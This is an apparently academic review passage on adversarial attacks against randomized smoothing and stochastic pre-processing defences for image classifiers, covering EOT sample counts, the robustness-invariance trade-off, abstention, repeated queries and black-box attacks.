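These measurements show that averaging matters when attacking a smoothed classifier, but they don't show that 128 samples are always enough. Every attack took 20 steps, so the attack with 128 samples used 128 times as many gradients as the attack with one. Using those extra gradients for more steps instead might have produced some of the same improvement. The attacks were also untargeted, and a targeted attack may need more samples if the classifier rarely predicts the target class on the noisy copies.

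Other researchers used far fewer samples. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) reports no significant gain beyond 10 samples against randomized defences on CIFAR-10. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, which measured how well perturbations transfer to other classifiers, most of the gain came from increasing the number of samples from one to five. The number needed depends on how much the gradients vary between draws, so a number that works for one defence may be too small for another.

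The *DRIFT* measurements are a clear example. The defence trains four small filters so that their gradients disagree, and passes each image through one of them, picked at random, before an unchanged network classifies it. Guesmi and Shafique attacked it on ImageNet, using a vision transformer and ℓ∞ budgets. They varied only the number of EOT samples and measured the percentage of images still classified correctly:

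| ℓ∞ budget | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96 | 77.20 | 76.14 |
| 2/255 | 74.55 | 64.50 | 60.79 |
| 4/255 | 57.62 | 44.39 | 38.57 |
| 8/255 | 37.51 | 24.81 | 18.47 |

At a budget of 4/255, accuracy fell by 13 points between 5 and 10 samples and by another 6 between 10 and 20. Accuracy was still falling, so even 38.57% may be too high. Yet the paper's main comparison with other defences used only five samples and gave an accuracy of 56.74% for the same network and budget. The exact values should also be treated with some caution, because the 81.96% accuracy under the weakest attack is higher than the 80.48% reported for the network on clean images.

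If the choice of filter is the only source of randomness, as their description suggests, the attacker can compute the exact average without random sampling. This takes four gradients, one for each filter, and so less computation than five random draws. Five draws include all four filters only 23% of the time, compared with 78% for ten draws and 99% for twenty, which may explain part of the decline in the table. This method doesn't work for Gaussian noise, because an attacker cannot list all its possible values. For a smoothed classifier, the practical test is to keep increasing $m$ until the attack's success rate stops rising.

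## Targeted attacks with many gradient samples

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues ran targeted attacks on smoothed classifiers for ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. They studied stochastic pre-processing defences, which randomly transform an image before classifying it. They wanted to know when averaging gradients over several random draws is worth the extra computation, and how well these defences still work once training has made a network insensitive to the randomness.

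### Smoothing on ImageNet at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.50

For the first question, they attacked two networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained on noisy images, one at each noise level:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set |
| Network | ResNet-50, trained at the σ under attack |
| Accuracy under noise, without an attack | 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.50 |
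| Budget | ℓ∞ norm of 8/255 |
| Target | The last of the 1,000 classes, for every image |
| PGD steps $k$ | 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 |
| EOT samples $m$ | 1, 5, 10 or 20 |
| Step size | 0.5/255, 1/255, 2/255 or 4/255, whichever worked best |
| Vote | 500 noisy copies, without abstentions |

An attack succeeds if the vote returns the target label after the attack but did not return it before. The successes can therefore include images that the classifier already got wrong, so subtracting the success rate from the accuracy doesn't give robust accuracy.

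Gao and colleagues compared attacks that use the same number of gradients, $k\times m$. At σ = 0.50 and 1,000 gradients, 100 steps with ten samples each succeeded on 40.3% of the images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one sample each. The 5.5-point gap is about 2.5 standard errors if we treat the two results as coming from different images. They came from the same images, so chance is probably an even less likely explanation.

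Gao and colleagues give only these success rates for smoothing on ImageNet as numbers and show the rest in charts, including the results at 500 gradients and at σ = 0.25. They report that at σ = 0.25 plain PGD performed well if it ran for enough steps, while at σ = 0.50 averaging improved the attack significantly for the same amount of computation. They also write that averaging always beat plain PGD at a fixed number of gradients, so it presumably had a small advantage at σ = 0.25 too.

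They ran the same comparison on a much less random defence, the noise injection step of Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT). BaRT applies several randomly chosen changes to each image, and its noise injection step picks one of six kinds of noise at random. With only 100 gradients, a targeted attack on ImageNet succeeded almost every time, whether it took ten steps with ten samples each or 100 steps with one, so averaging had little room to improve the result.

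Smoothing at σ = 0.50 is therefore random enough for averaging gradients to strengthen the attack, while noise injection isn't. This is consistent with *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), where an EOT attack was no stronger than standard PGD against a defence that adds randomness inside the network.

The 40.3% success rate is a lower bound on the σ = 0.50 classifier's vulnerability at this budget. The study's strongest attacks used 20 samples per step, while the untargeted attacks of Salman and colleagues kept improving up to 128. The study's attacks all aimed at one fixed class, and some targets are much easier to reach than others.

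### Why plain PGD needs small steps

Gao and colleagues found that plain PGD worked better with small steps, while attacks that averaged many gradient samples needed larger ones. They suggest that averaging makes the gradient reliable enough for a larger step.

The way PGD moves under an ℓ∞ budget supports this explanation. Each step moves every colour value up or down by the full step size, depending on the sign of its gradient. If noise often reverses the sign, the change to that value wanders between −8/255 and +8/255. With steps of 4/255, a random walk crosses this range in roughly 16 steps, so the final perturbation depends mostly on the last few gradients. With steps of 0.5/255, the crossing takes about 1,000 steps, so small steps also average the gradients, and the final perturbation reflects most of the attack.

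This leaves some doubt about the 5.5-point gap at σ = 0.50. The smallest step size Gao and colleagues tried on smoothing was 0.5/255, but plain PGD used steps of only 0.1/255 against two of the five older defences they re-examined. A smaller step might have closed part of the gap on smoothing too.

Momentum also provides some averaging, because it combines each new gradient with earlier ones. *Demystify Random Transform Defenses* (Sitawarin, 2022) attributes the strength of a new attack on random transformations to the variance of its gradient estimates, and suggests the finding may apply to randomized smoothing. Gao and colleagues cite related work by Sitawarin in which an optimiser with several momentum terms made PGD much stronger.

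### Targeted and untargeted results

The ImageNet attacks on smoothing were all targeted, so they don't show how much an untargeted attack would gain from averaging gradients. Against noise injection, plain PGD was strong enough for both targeted and untargeted attacks. Gao and colleagues expect averaging to help targeted attacks more often, because these attacks have a stricter goal and may need more precise gradients.

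For one ImageNet image, Gao and colleagues compared perturbations made with one gradient sample per step and with ten, using the same total number of gradients. Averaging ten samples made the perturbations slightly smoother, and the difference was larger at high noise levels and in targeted attacks. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single image, but it is consistent with the success rates.

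Success rates for untargeted and targeted attacks aren't directly comparable. For untargeted attacks, Gao and colleagues exclude images that the classifier already gets wrong. For targeted attacks, they exclude only images that already have the target label.

### The trade-off between robustness and invariance

For the second question, Gao and colleagues argue that random defences face a trade-off. A network is invariant to a random transformation if the transformation doesn't change its answer. For a classifier $F$ and a transformation $t_\theta$ with random setting θ, perfect invariance means

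$$F(t_\theta(x))=F(x)\quad\text{for every image } x \text{ and every } \theta.$$

The argument runs as follows:

1. The defender adds noise to the input of a network that has never seen noisy images. The network reacts strongly to the noise, so its answer depends less on the attacker's perturbation, and the attack often fails.
2. The same reaction makes the network misclassify ordinary images, so the defence is of little use.
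3. To recover accuracy, the defender trains the network on noisy images, and it learns to ignore the noise.
4. The noise now has less effect on the answers and gradients that an attacker relies on, so attacks succeed more often.

If the network were perfectly invariant to the noise, it would give the same answers and gradients as it would without it, and the defence would do nothing. Gao and colleagues conclude that random transformations don't provide the inherent robustness that adversarial training does, and that the apparent robustness comes from errors the randomness causes.

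### A one-dimensional model of the trade-off

Gao and colleagues prove the trade-off for a simple problem. Each data point has a label $y$, which is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and a single value $x$ drawn from $\mathcal{N}(y,1)$. The undefended classifier returns the sign of $x$. An attacker may move $x$ by up to ε in either direction.

The defence adds a random number θ, drawn from $\mathcal{N}(1,\sigma^2)$, to each input $x$. Because θ has a mean of 1, this shifts the data to the right by 1 on average. The defended classifier returns the sign of $x+\theta-k$, where $k$ is the decision boundary. Training on the shifted data moves the boundary from $k=0$ to the best position, $k=1$.

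With σ = 1, the share of points that the classifier gets right before the attack is

$$A(k)=\frac12\left[\Phi\left(\frac{k}{\sqrt2}\right)+\Phi\left(\frac{2-k}{\sqrt2}\right)\right],$$

and the share that it still gets right after the attack is

$$B(k)=\frac12\left[\Phi\left(\frac{k-\varepsilon}{\sqrt2}\right)+\Phi\left(\frac{2-k-\varepsilon}{\sqrt2}\right)\right].$$

Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as $B/A$, the share of initially correct points that remain correct. The theorem assumes σ = 1 and ε = 1. As $k$ increases from 0 to 1, the defended classifier agrees more often with the undefended one and its accuracy rises, while $B/A$ falls. A large vote then averages out the remaining noise, restoring the original classifier's accuracy and robustness along with the classifier itself.

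Much of this result comes from the definition of robust accuracy. At ε = 1 the two terms in $B$ are Φ of a number and Φ of its negative, which add up to 1. $B$ is therefore exactly one half wherever the boundary is, and

$$\frac{B}{A}=\frac{1}{2A(k)}.$$

Anything that raises accuracy before the attack lowers this ratio, even though accuracy after the attack does not change.

The usual definition of robust accuracy counts all points, including those the classifier got wrong from the start. The table gives both measures at each stage, and its last three columns use the same formulas for three attack sizes. The formula gives a ratio of 70.4% for noise with the old boundary. Gao and colleagues report this figure in one place and 67.7% in another.

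| Stage | Accuracy before attack | $B/A$ at ε = 1 | $B$ at ε = 0.5 | $B$ at ε = 1 | $B$ at ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 69.1% | 50% | 30.9% |
| Noise, old boundary | 71.1% | 70.4% | 60.9% | 50% | 39.1% |
| Noise, retrained boundary | 76.0% | 65.8% | 63.8% | 50% | 36.2% |
| Noise, retrained boundary, large vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 69.1% | 50% | 30.9% |

At ε = 0.5, retraining and voting raise the share of correct answers under attack from 60.9% to 69.1%, so invariance helps. At ε = 1.5, they lower it from 39.1% to 30.9%. An attack this strong pushes most points across the boundary. Noise moves some of them back by chance, but a large vote averages out this effect. By the usual measure, the trade-off in this model exists only for attacks strong enough to make the classifier wrong more than half the time.

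The model also differs from randomized smoothing, whose Gaussian noise has a mean of zero. With zero-mean noise, the best boundary in this problem would stay at zero, and training would have nothing to correct. Real networks still need training with noise because they respond to noisy images in ways that a one-dimensional linear classifier cannot represent.

### Tracking the attack during fine-tuning

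Gao and colleagues tested the trade-off on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They started with a ResNet-34 with 96.9% accuracy on clean test images and fine-tuned it for 30 epochs (passes through the training data) on images processed by the defence. For smoothing, they fine-tuned a separate model at each noise level, from 0.10 to 0.50. They attacked 1,000 test images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, using 200 steps of AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The attack used only one random draw per step, while each prediction was a vote over 500 noisy copies.

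When σ was 0.3 or more, the targeted attack almost never succeeded before fine-tuning but succeeded much more often afterward. When Gao and colleagues repeated the attack at different points during fine-tuning, it became more effective as the network adapted to the noise. Untargeted attacks showed the same trend, though the trade-off was clearer for targeted ones. Fine-tuning did make the network useful, and the code released with the paper, *stochastic preprocessing defenses*, lists an accuracy of 92.36% for the ImageNette network fine-tuned at σ = 0.50.

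The effect was stronger for BaRT, tested with up to six transformations. Fine-tuning raised accuracy above 90% and attack success to nearly 100%. Much of the robustness disappeared before accuracy recovered, so a defender couldn't keep both by stopping fine-tuning early.

With smoothing, attack success may have risen because the classifier became easier to fool or because the attack became better at finding its weaknesses. A network trained on noise probably has gradients that vary less from draw to draw, which would help an attack that uses only one draw per step. Gao and colleagues defend the comparison by pointing out that the attack was the same throughout, but this makes it a fair test of that one attack, not necessarily of the classifier's true robustness.

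### The targeted attack on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 experiment reduces this problem because it averages over 20 samples per step. Gao and colleagues attacked the 110-layer networks of Cohen and colleagues with 100 steps of size 1/255 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The target was label 9, "truck", for every image. They compared networks before and after fine-tuning at each noise level:

| σ | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after |
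|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

Gao and colleagues see these results as consistent with their findings on ImageNette. Attack success rises with invariance at every noise level, but the networks before fine-tuning are a poor baseline at the three larger noise levels, where they do little better than guessing. A classifier that labels every image a frog would also have 10% accuracy, and a targeted attack for "truck" would never succeed against it. Mohapatra and colleagues found that a smoothed network behaved almost this way when they left out noise training.

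Fine-tuning looks much better if we count correct answers. At σ = 0.25, the fine-tuned network labelled 77.9% of the images correctly before the attack, and the attack turned at most 29.5% into trucks. So for at least 48.4% of the images, the network was right before the attack, and either the attack failed or the image already counted as a truck. Without fine-tuning, this share is at most 14.7%, because the network labelled only that many images correctly before the attack. The same calculation gives at least 53.0% with fine-tuning and at most 12.3% without it at σ = 0.50, and at least 44.4% and at most 10.1% at σ = 1.00. At σ = 0.12, it gives at least 20.5% and at most 23.4%, which doesn't show which network did better. These figures are not robust accuracies, because an untargeted attack might have succeeded where this one failed.

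Attack success on the fine-tuned networks falls from 63.1% at σ = 0.12 to 12.3% at σ = 1.00, although every network was trained for its own noise level. The trade-off alone doesn't explain this drop. More noise may make the vote harder to change, or it may make the gradients less accurate. Gao and colleagues used the same 20 samples and the same step size at every σ, so the attack was probably furthest from its full strength at σ = 1.00.

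Gao and colleagues' own comments on DiffPure support this concern. DiffPure is a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Gao and colleagues argue that the trade-off should apply to it as well, and they call its evaluation potentially inadequate because it used only 100 PGD steps and 20 to 30 EOT samples. Their CIFAR-10 attack on smoothing also used 100 steps, with 20 samples.

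### Does the argument apply to a large vote?

The trade-off is easiest to defend for a classifier that makes one noisy prediction per image. It sometimes gives the right answer by chance, even when the attack has made a wrong answer more likely. Voting over many noisy predictions removes nearly all of this chance, so any remaining robustness must come from the smoothed classifier $g$ itself.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) separates the two sources of robustness by comparing ordinary smoothing with a deterministic version that reuses the same noise for every prediction. Under PGD, the two versions had the same robust accuracy once the vote included about five copies. The benefit came from combining several predictions near the original image, and fresh randomness added nothing measurable.

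In the one-dimensional model, the combined prediction is no better than the undefended classifier, because smoothing adds no robustness to a linear classifier. But smoothing can greatly change the irregular boundary of a neural network, so the proof doesn't show that a real network with a large vote is no better than an undefended one.

A useful classifier cannot be perfectly invariant to Gaussian noise, because a network whose predictions never changed under noise would have to give every image the same label. A defender can at most make the classifier nearly invariant around the images that matter.

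A large certified radius requires near-invariance to noise, so training the network to ignore noise makes $g$ provably more robust, even if it also makes some attacks on the base classifier easier.

In experiments by Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, networks trained on noise became more robust. This also suggests that invariance does not only remove protection, since that would have made the networks easier to attack.

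A narrower claim still holds. Randomness that merely confuses an attack stops working once the network adapts to it, and a defender shouldn't count a failed attack on an untrained network as robustness. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), a blog post about their paper, Gao and colleagues write that they found no evidence that stochastic pre-processing works against white-box attackers. They name randomized smoothing as the only exception because it can certify a decision.

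### Attack budgets and certified radii

None of these success rates contradicts a certificate. Gao and colleagues computed no radii, and on CIFAR-10 their budget allows perturbations well beyond the largest radius that 100,000 draws can certify at σ = 0.12 or σ = 0.25. On ImageNet, where an image has 150,528 values at the usual input size, the same budget allows an ℓ2 norm of about 12.2, while the largest certifiable radius at σ = 0.50 is 1.91.

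On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50 and σ = 1.00, the ceilings are high enough that a certificate can cover the whole budget for a few images. The attack cannot succeed on those images unless the certificate is false. Typical radii are much smaller. Khilji and colleagues measured a median certified radius of 0.25 for ordinary Gaussian smoothing on CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set of 2,021 images. That is about a seventh of the ℓ2 norm of 1.74 that the budget allows.

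### Later attacks on CIFAR-10

Nobody seems to have repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in 2025 or 2026, or published a larger targeted EOT attack on Gaussian smoothing. Recent work has used similar attacks on other defences. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) tests purification, which tries to remove the perturbation before classification. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it uses 200 PGD steps with 20 EOT samples per step, or 4,000 gradients per image, compared with the 2,000 used by Gao and colleagues.

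*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tests black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only the classifier's scores, on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18. It uses the Square attack, which searches without gradients, and averages several queries at each point. The attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one noise-based defence, iRND, and about 70% of the time against two others. The paper's own defence randomly rescales the network's raw scores. Against one setting of that defence, success rose from 40.5% with one query per point to 50.5% with five and 55.5% with ten. Averaging helps there too, but these defences use a different kind of randomness from a majority vote over many copies of an image with Gaussian noise.

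The success rates against smoothed CIFAR-10 networks, 29.5% at σ = 0.25 and 18.1% at σ = 0.50, have therefore not been checked with stronger attacks. The obvious next experiment would keep the same networks and budget, raise the number of samples to 128 or more, tune the step size for each σ, and try each of the nine wrong labels as the target.

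## What randomness adds when the classifier is in use

The certificate applies to the ideal classifier $g$, but users get answers from a vote over a finite number of noisy copies of the input, drawn again for each call. When one label has a clear lead in the vote, this sampled classifier almost always agrees with $g$. Near a decision boundary, its answers can change from one call to the next, which helps some attackers and hinders others.

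### When the vote is nearly even

Suppose that there are two labels and the base classifier gives the right one to 60% of the noisy copies of an image. The ideal classifier $g$ then always returns the right label. A majority vote over 100 copies returns the wrong one about 1.7% of the time. The table shows how quickly this error changes with the share of the right label, for a plain majority vote that never abstains:

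| Share of the right label | Wrong answer in one vote of 100 | At least one wrong answer in 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 13% | Almost certain |
| 60% | 1.7% | 82% |
| 65% | 0.07% | 7% |
| 70% | 0.0009% | 0.09% |

More votes make the sampled classifier more reliable. When the top class has a 55% share, a vote over 1,000 noisy copies is wrong only about 0.07% of the time. But no finite number of votes makes the classifier reliable on every image, because an attacker can always look for an image closer to the boundary. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) point out in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack* that the answer is random exactly on the boundary, however many copies are used.

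They conclude that the usual definition of an adversarial example doesn't fit a randomized classifier, and propose one with a probability in it. An adversarial example of level $P_a$ is an image $x_a$ on which the sampled classifier disagrees with the ideal classifier's answer for the original image $x$ with probability at least $P_a$. An attacker who wants a high level has to go past the boundary, and the radius theorem gives a minimum for how far. The straight line from $x$ to $x_a$ crosses the boundary somewhere. That crossing is at least $R$ away from $x$. It is also at least $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(q)$ away from $x_a$, where $q$ is the wrong label's share of the vote at $x_a$, because the theorem protects wrong labels as well as right ones. With two labels, therefore,

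$$\|x_a-x\|_2\;\ge\;R+\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q).$$

To win 80% of the time, the wrong label needs a share of 80% with a single vote, 67% with five votes and 54% with 101. At σ = 0.25, these shares require an extra distance of 0.21, 0.11 and 0.03, respectively. Using fewer votes therefore makes it harder for an attacker to get a reliable result.

### Forced abstention inside the certified radius

PREDICT avoids most wrong answers by abstaining when the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can exploit this with a perturbation slightly shorter than $R$, which leaves the right label with just over half of the vote and its rival with just under half. The certificate is still correct, since $g$ keeps its label, but PREDICT abstains on most calls. This matters wherever abstentions are a burden, for instance if a person then has to check the image.

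They suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the leading label stays ahead of every other label by some margin. They don't work this out, but the formula for the guaranteed share of the vote gives one version directly. If the label has to keep at least a share $q$, the radius is

$$R_q=\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(q)\big).$$

The next table applies this to an image with $p_A$ = 0.9 at σ = 0.25, whose ordinary certified radius is 0.32. In each row, $q$ is large enough for PREDICT to return the correct label at least 99% of the time at α = 0.001, even if all the other votes go to one other class.

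| Votes per prediction | Share needed, $q$ | Radius with a dependable answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77% | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 59% | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 53% | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 51% | 0.31 |

With 100 votes, an attacker may be able to make the classifier abstain often using a perturbation less than half the certified radius. With 10,000 votes, nearly the whole radius is safe from this attack. A defender who certifies an image with 100,000 votes but predicts with 100 to save time can therefore get much less protection than the certificate seems to offer.

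### Repeated queries

Some attackers need only one wrong answer. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Keane Lucas and colleagues study an attacker who keeps submitting the same image until the classifier mislabels it. They call this the Nag Factor. The attacker needs only the returned label and doesn't have to compute anything. The threat is realistic when queries are easy to make and carry little risk.

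They measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with a base classifier trained on noisy images. For each test image, they ran 100,000 noisy copies through the base classifier, shuffled the resulting labels and divided them into groups of $n$. The most common label in each group counted as one prediction, so $n$ = 100 gave 1,000 predictions per image. From these they estimated the probability $p$ that a single prediction is right. If predictions are independent, the probability that $N$ predictions are all right is $p^N$.

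They compared this with their deterministic version of smoothing, which reuses the same noise for every prediction, so repeating a query gains nothing. Its accuracy stayed level as the number of attempts rose, while the accuracy of ordinary smoothing fell below it at every vote size they tried, including 100 copies. None of the test images had an adversarial perturbation, and the errors came from those on which the vote was already fairly close.

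An attacker who repeatedly submits a perturbed image doesn't have to reach the boundary. In the example with $p_A$ = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, the theorem guarantees the right label 60% of the vote only up to a distance of about 0.26. Against a worst-case base classifier, an attacker who moves the image that far and makes 100 calls, each with 100 votes, has a roughly 80% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. The certified radius of 0.32 is still correct for $g$.

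The experiment left out abstention, which changes the results a great deal. With a 60% share and 100 votes, PREDICT returns the right label on about 9% of calls, the wrong label on about one in 20 million, and abstains on the rest. The worst case is an image almost exactly on the boundary, where the wrong label passes the test on about 0.04% of calls, and 1,000 calls have only about a 35% chance of producing at least one wrong label. The drawback is that PREDICT often abstains on images near the boundary.

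Storing past answers is a weaker remedy. It stops an attacker who resends exactly the same file, but the attacker could still get a new vote by changing one colour value by a single step.

Lucas and colleagues also offer a short proof that fixed noise is always at least as good against repetition. They write $q$ for the accuracy of the fixed-noise version and state that $p^N\le q$. This is true on average over the choice of the fixed noise, because the average of $q$ is $p$, which is at least $p^N$. It is not true for each image, because once the noise is fixed, the classifier is either always right or always wrong on a given image. An image with $p$ = 0.983 has a 1.7% chance of always being misclassified, in which case $q$ is 0 while $p^N$ is still positive.

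Whether the noise is fixed or drawn afresh on each call matters to an attacker who can choose among many images. With fixed noise, the classifier will misclassify some of them, and an attacker who finds one can reuse it indefinitely. With fresh noise, many more images can cause an error, but the same image may not cause another on the next call.

### Smoothing with fixed noise

Fresh noise may help a persistent attacker, and Lucas and colleagues found that it gave no protection against PGD once the vote included about five noisy copies. They attribute the classifier's robustness to the averaging instead.

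This is somewhat surprising, because fixed noise should be easier to attack. If the noise vectors are $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_n$, the fixed-noise classifier returns the most common label among

$$f(x+\varepsilon_1),\ f(x+\varepsilon_2),\ \dots,\ f(x+\varepsilon_n).$$

An attacker who knows these noise vectors faces an ordinary deterministic classifier. With five votes and two labels, the attacker only needs to change the labels of three known noisy images, regardless of how the classifier labels the image under other noise. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch between theory and experiment and recommend studying how much knowledge of the seed helps. Either a perturbation that fools several known noisy copies tends to fool most others too, or their attack was too weak to exploit the known noise.

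Fixing the noise also invalidates the certificate. PREDICT agrees with $g$ with high probability only if the noise is independent of the image. An attacker who knows the noise can choose the image to suit it, which breaks this condition, and the vote can then differ from $g$ even where $g$ provably keeps its label. Voráček and Hein could safely reuse noise when certifying a test set because nobody had chosen those images with the noise in mind. A larger fixed set leaves the attacker less to exploit, but the radius theorem does not cover it. The standard guarantee therefore requires fresh noise, even though fresh noise made no visible difference to PGD.

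The main practical argument for a fixed-noise version is that it is easier to test. Lucas and colleagues propose a check called Subspace Grid-sweep, which takes a slice of one to six dimensions through the space around an image and tries points on a regular grid. It then runs PGD inside the same slice. If the grid finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, the gradients are probably misleading. This check needs a classifier that always gives the same answer for the same image.

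They tried it on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence with a discontinuous activation function. Within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, the grid found 95% of the images that at least one search method could break, while PGD found 63% with one start and 91% with 20. On an undefended network, PGD found all such images with ten starts. They did not run the check on smoothing, but a copy with fixed noise would make it possible. A defender could test such a copy and still draw fresh noise when the classifier is in use.

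### Black-box attacks do worse against small votes

Randomness hinders attackers who see only the returned label. Many of their methods start from an image that already has a wrong label, far from the original, and search for the decision boundary between the two by bisection. They test the midpoint, keep the half in which the label changes, and repeat. If the noise changes the label returned at one midpoint, the search continues in the wrong half and ends away from the boundary.

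Maho and colleagues tested three such attacks, RayS, SurFree and HopSkipJump, on 200 ImageNet images with up to 2,000 queries per image. They smoothed an ordinary ResNet-50 at σ = 0.05, which lowered accuracy by 3%, and at σ = 0.15, which lowered it by 12%. They also smoothed a network trained on noisy images at σ = 0.25, with an accuracy loss of about 12%. They measured the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations the attacks found.

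All three attacks needed larger perturbations when the vote had fewer copies. HopSkipJump needs a point exactly on the boundary, which it finds by bisection. It then sends slightly altered versions of that image to estimate the boundary's direction. When the bisection missed the boundary, all the altered images sometimes got the same label and the attack crashed. SurFree was also affected, because it relies on a smooth boundary. RayS was affected least, since it uses bisection only to shorten a perturbation it has already found.

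More noise helped little. The noise-trained network at σ = 0.25 had about the same accuracy and robustness as the ordinary network at σ = 0.15, and against RayS it was less robust than ResNet-50 without smoothing. These results favour few draws and weak noise, but large certified radii require many draws and strong noise.

The perturbations were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii. Much of this gap probably reflects weak attacks, though Maho and colleagues present it as a gap between theory and practice. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet network using gradients, they found adversarial examples within twice the certified radius for 53% of the images. The networks and noise levels differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they make a true 30-fold gap very doubtful.

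The success test in the black-box study also inflates the perturbation lengths a little. For an adversarial example of level 80%, Maho and colleagues required 80% of the individual votes to be wrong. But with 100 votes, the majority would be wrong four times out of five if each vote had about a 54% chance of being wrong. They report that the stricter levels made only a small difference.

The protection also doesn't seem hard to overcome. An attacker can send each query ten times and follow the majority, which makes the answers about as steady as a vote ten times as large. This takes ten times as many queries, which may be too many if the service limits or charges for them. The same small vote is also the easiest to beat by repeating a call. With five copies and a 60% share for the right label, a single call is wrong 32% of the time, and at least one of ten calls is wrong 98% of the time.

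### Is EOT a transfer attack?

Attackers with access to the gradients don't need to search for the decision boundary, but they still can't know which noise the defender will draw. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, argue that this makes expectation over transformation (EOT) a kind of transfer attack, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on one model and uses it on another. With EOT, the attacker computes the perturbation for an average over many noise draws, and the defender then classifies the perturbed image using a new draw.

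They studied purification with a diffusion model, the approach that DiffPure uses. The noise has an enormous effect on the purified image, about 170 times that of small changes to the input. Each prediction came from a single random run, without a vote. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 40 PGD steps, they measured:

| How the attack treats the noise | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
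| Attacks one fixed draw, then tests on another | 77.4% |
| Uses uncontrolled noise throughout | 71.9% |
| Averages 15 draws per step (EOT) | 59.3% |
| Knows the draw used in the test | 23.7% |

Liu and Wei also found that perturbations for two different fixed draws had a correlation of only 0.08. EOT raised the correlation with the perturbation for the test draw to 0.17, which is still low. They conclude that EOT cannot remove the effect of the randomness, and they regard only the robustness that remains when the noise is known as genuine.

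This result conflicts with what Lucas and colleagues found for DiffPure. Their fixed-noise version was 67% accurate under attack, compared with 88% for the original. Alternating between two noise patterns raised this to 83%, and three patterns matched the original. They concluded that most of the robustness came from removing the noise rather than from its randomness. But they used the published attack on DiffPure, which later work found too weak because it approximated the gradients. Liu and Wei computed the full gradients. They also cite estimates for DiffPure that fell from 70.64% in the original evaluation to 46.84% with full gradients and EOT, and to 16.8% in a separate study with known noise. Uncertainty about the noise does seem to account for much of the measured robustness of purification with a single draw.

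Whether that robustness is genuine depends on the threat model. An attacker can't know random numbers that the defender hasn't drawn yet, so the 23.7% applies to a defence whose noise has leaked. *Stochastic Security*, which purifies images with a different kind of generative model, treats the average over all draws as the classifier to defend. On this view, EOT follows the gradient of the defended classifier, so the attack doesn't have to transfer. When the defence averaged about ten draws, the predicted labels of some images changed from call to call, but with about 150 draws it consistently classified those images correctly.

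A large vote brings the classifier in use close to that average, so the transfer argument should weaken as the vote grows. A rough model shows by how much. Suppose that the defender averages scores over $n$ draws and the attacker averages gradients over $m$ other draws. Let $v$ be the squared length of the random part of a one-draw gradient, divided by the squared length of the exact gradient. In high dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the two averaged gradients is then about

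$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+v/m)(1+v/n)}}.$$

A correlation of 0.08 between two single draws corresponds to a $v$ of about 11. For $m$ = 15 and $n$ = 1, the formula then gives 0.22, fairly close to the measured 0.17, even though a 40-step perturbation isn't a single gradient. In the table, $v$ and $m$ stay fixed while the number of defender draws increases. Lengths are relative to the exact gradient.

| Defender's draws, $n$ | Length of the defender's gradient | Cosine with the EOT gradient | Length × cosine |
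|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The last column measures how fast a step along the EOT gradient changes the defender's scores, and it doesn't depend on $n$. With one draw the attack points in a poor direction, but the defender's gradient is long enough to compensate. Däubener and Fischer, in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, give a general version of this argument. They show that, for a locally linear classifier, an attack fails if its length is less than

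$$\frac{\text{lead of the right label}}{\text{length of the gradient}\times\text{cosine}},$$

as long as the cosine is positive. Here the lead is the difference between two average scores, and the gradient is that of this difference. Drawing more samples at prediction time raises the cosine and shortens the gradient, and on average the two effects cancel. They therefore conclude that the size of the defender's sample doesn't affect robustness. More samples on the attacker's side do help, but even an unlimited number can't make the cosine reach 1 while the defender's draw remains random.

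A low correlation therefore shows how much an attacker would gain by knowing the noise, but it is not enough to show that EOT is weak against the defence as a whole. An attacker who knows the noise can follow the defender's own gradient, so the scores change at the rate in the second column. This is 4.6 times as fast as with EOT when the defender uses one draw, and 1.4 times as fast with 100. Raising EOT's $m$ from 15 to 128 reduces the advantage at 100 draws to about 10%.

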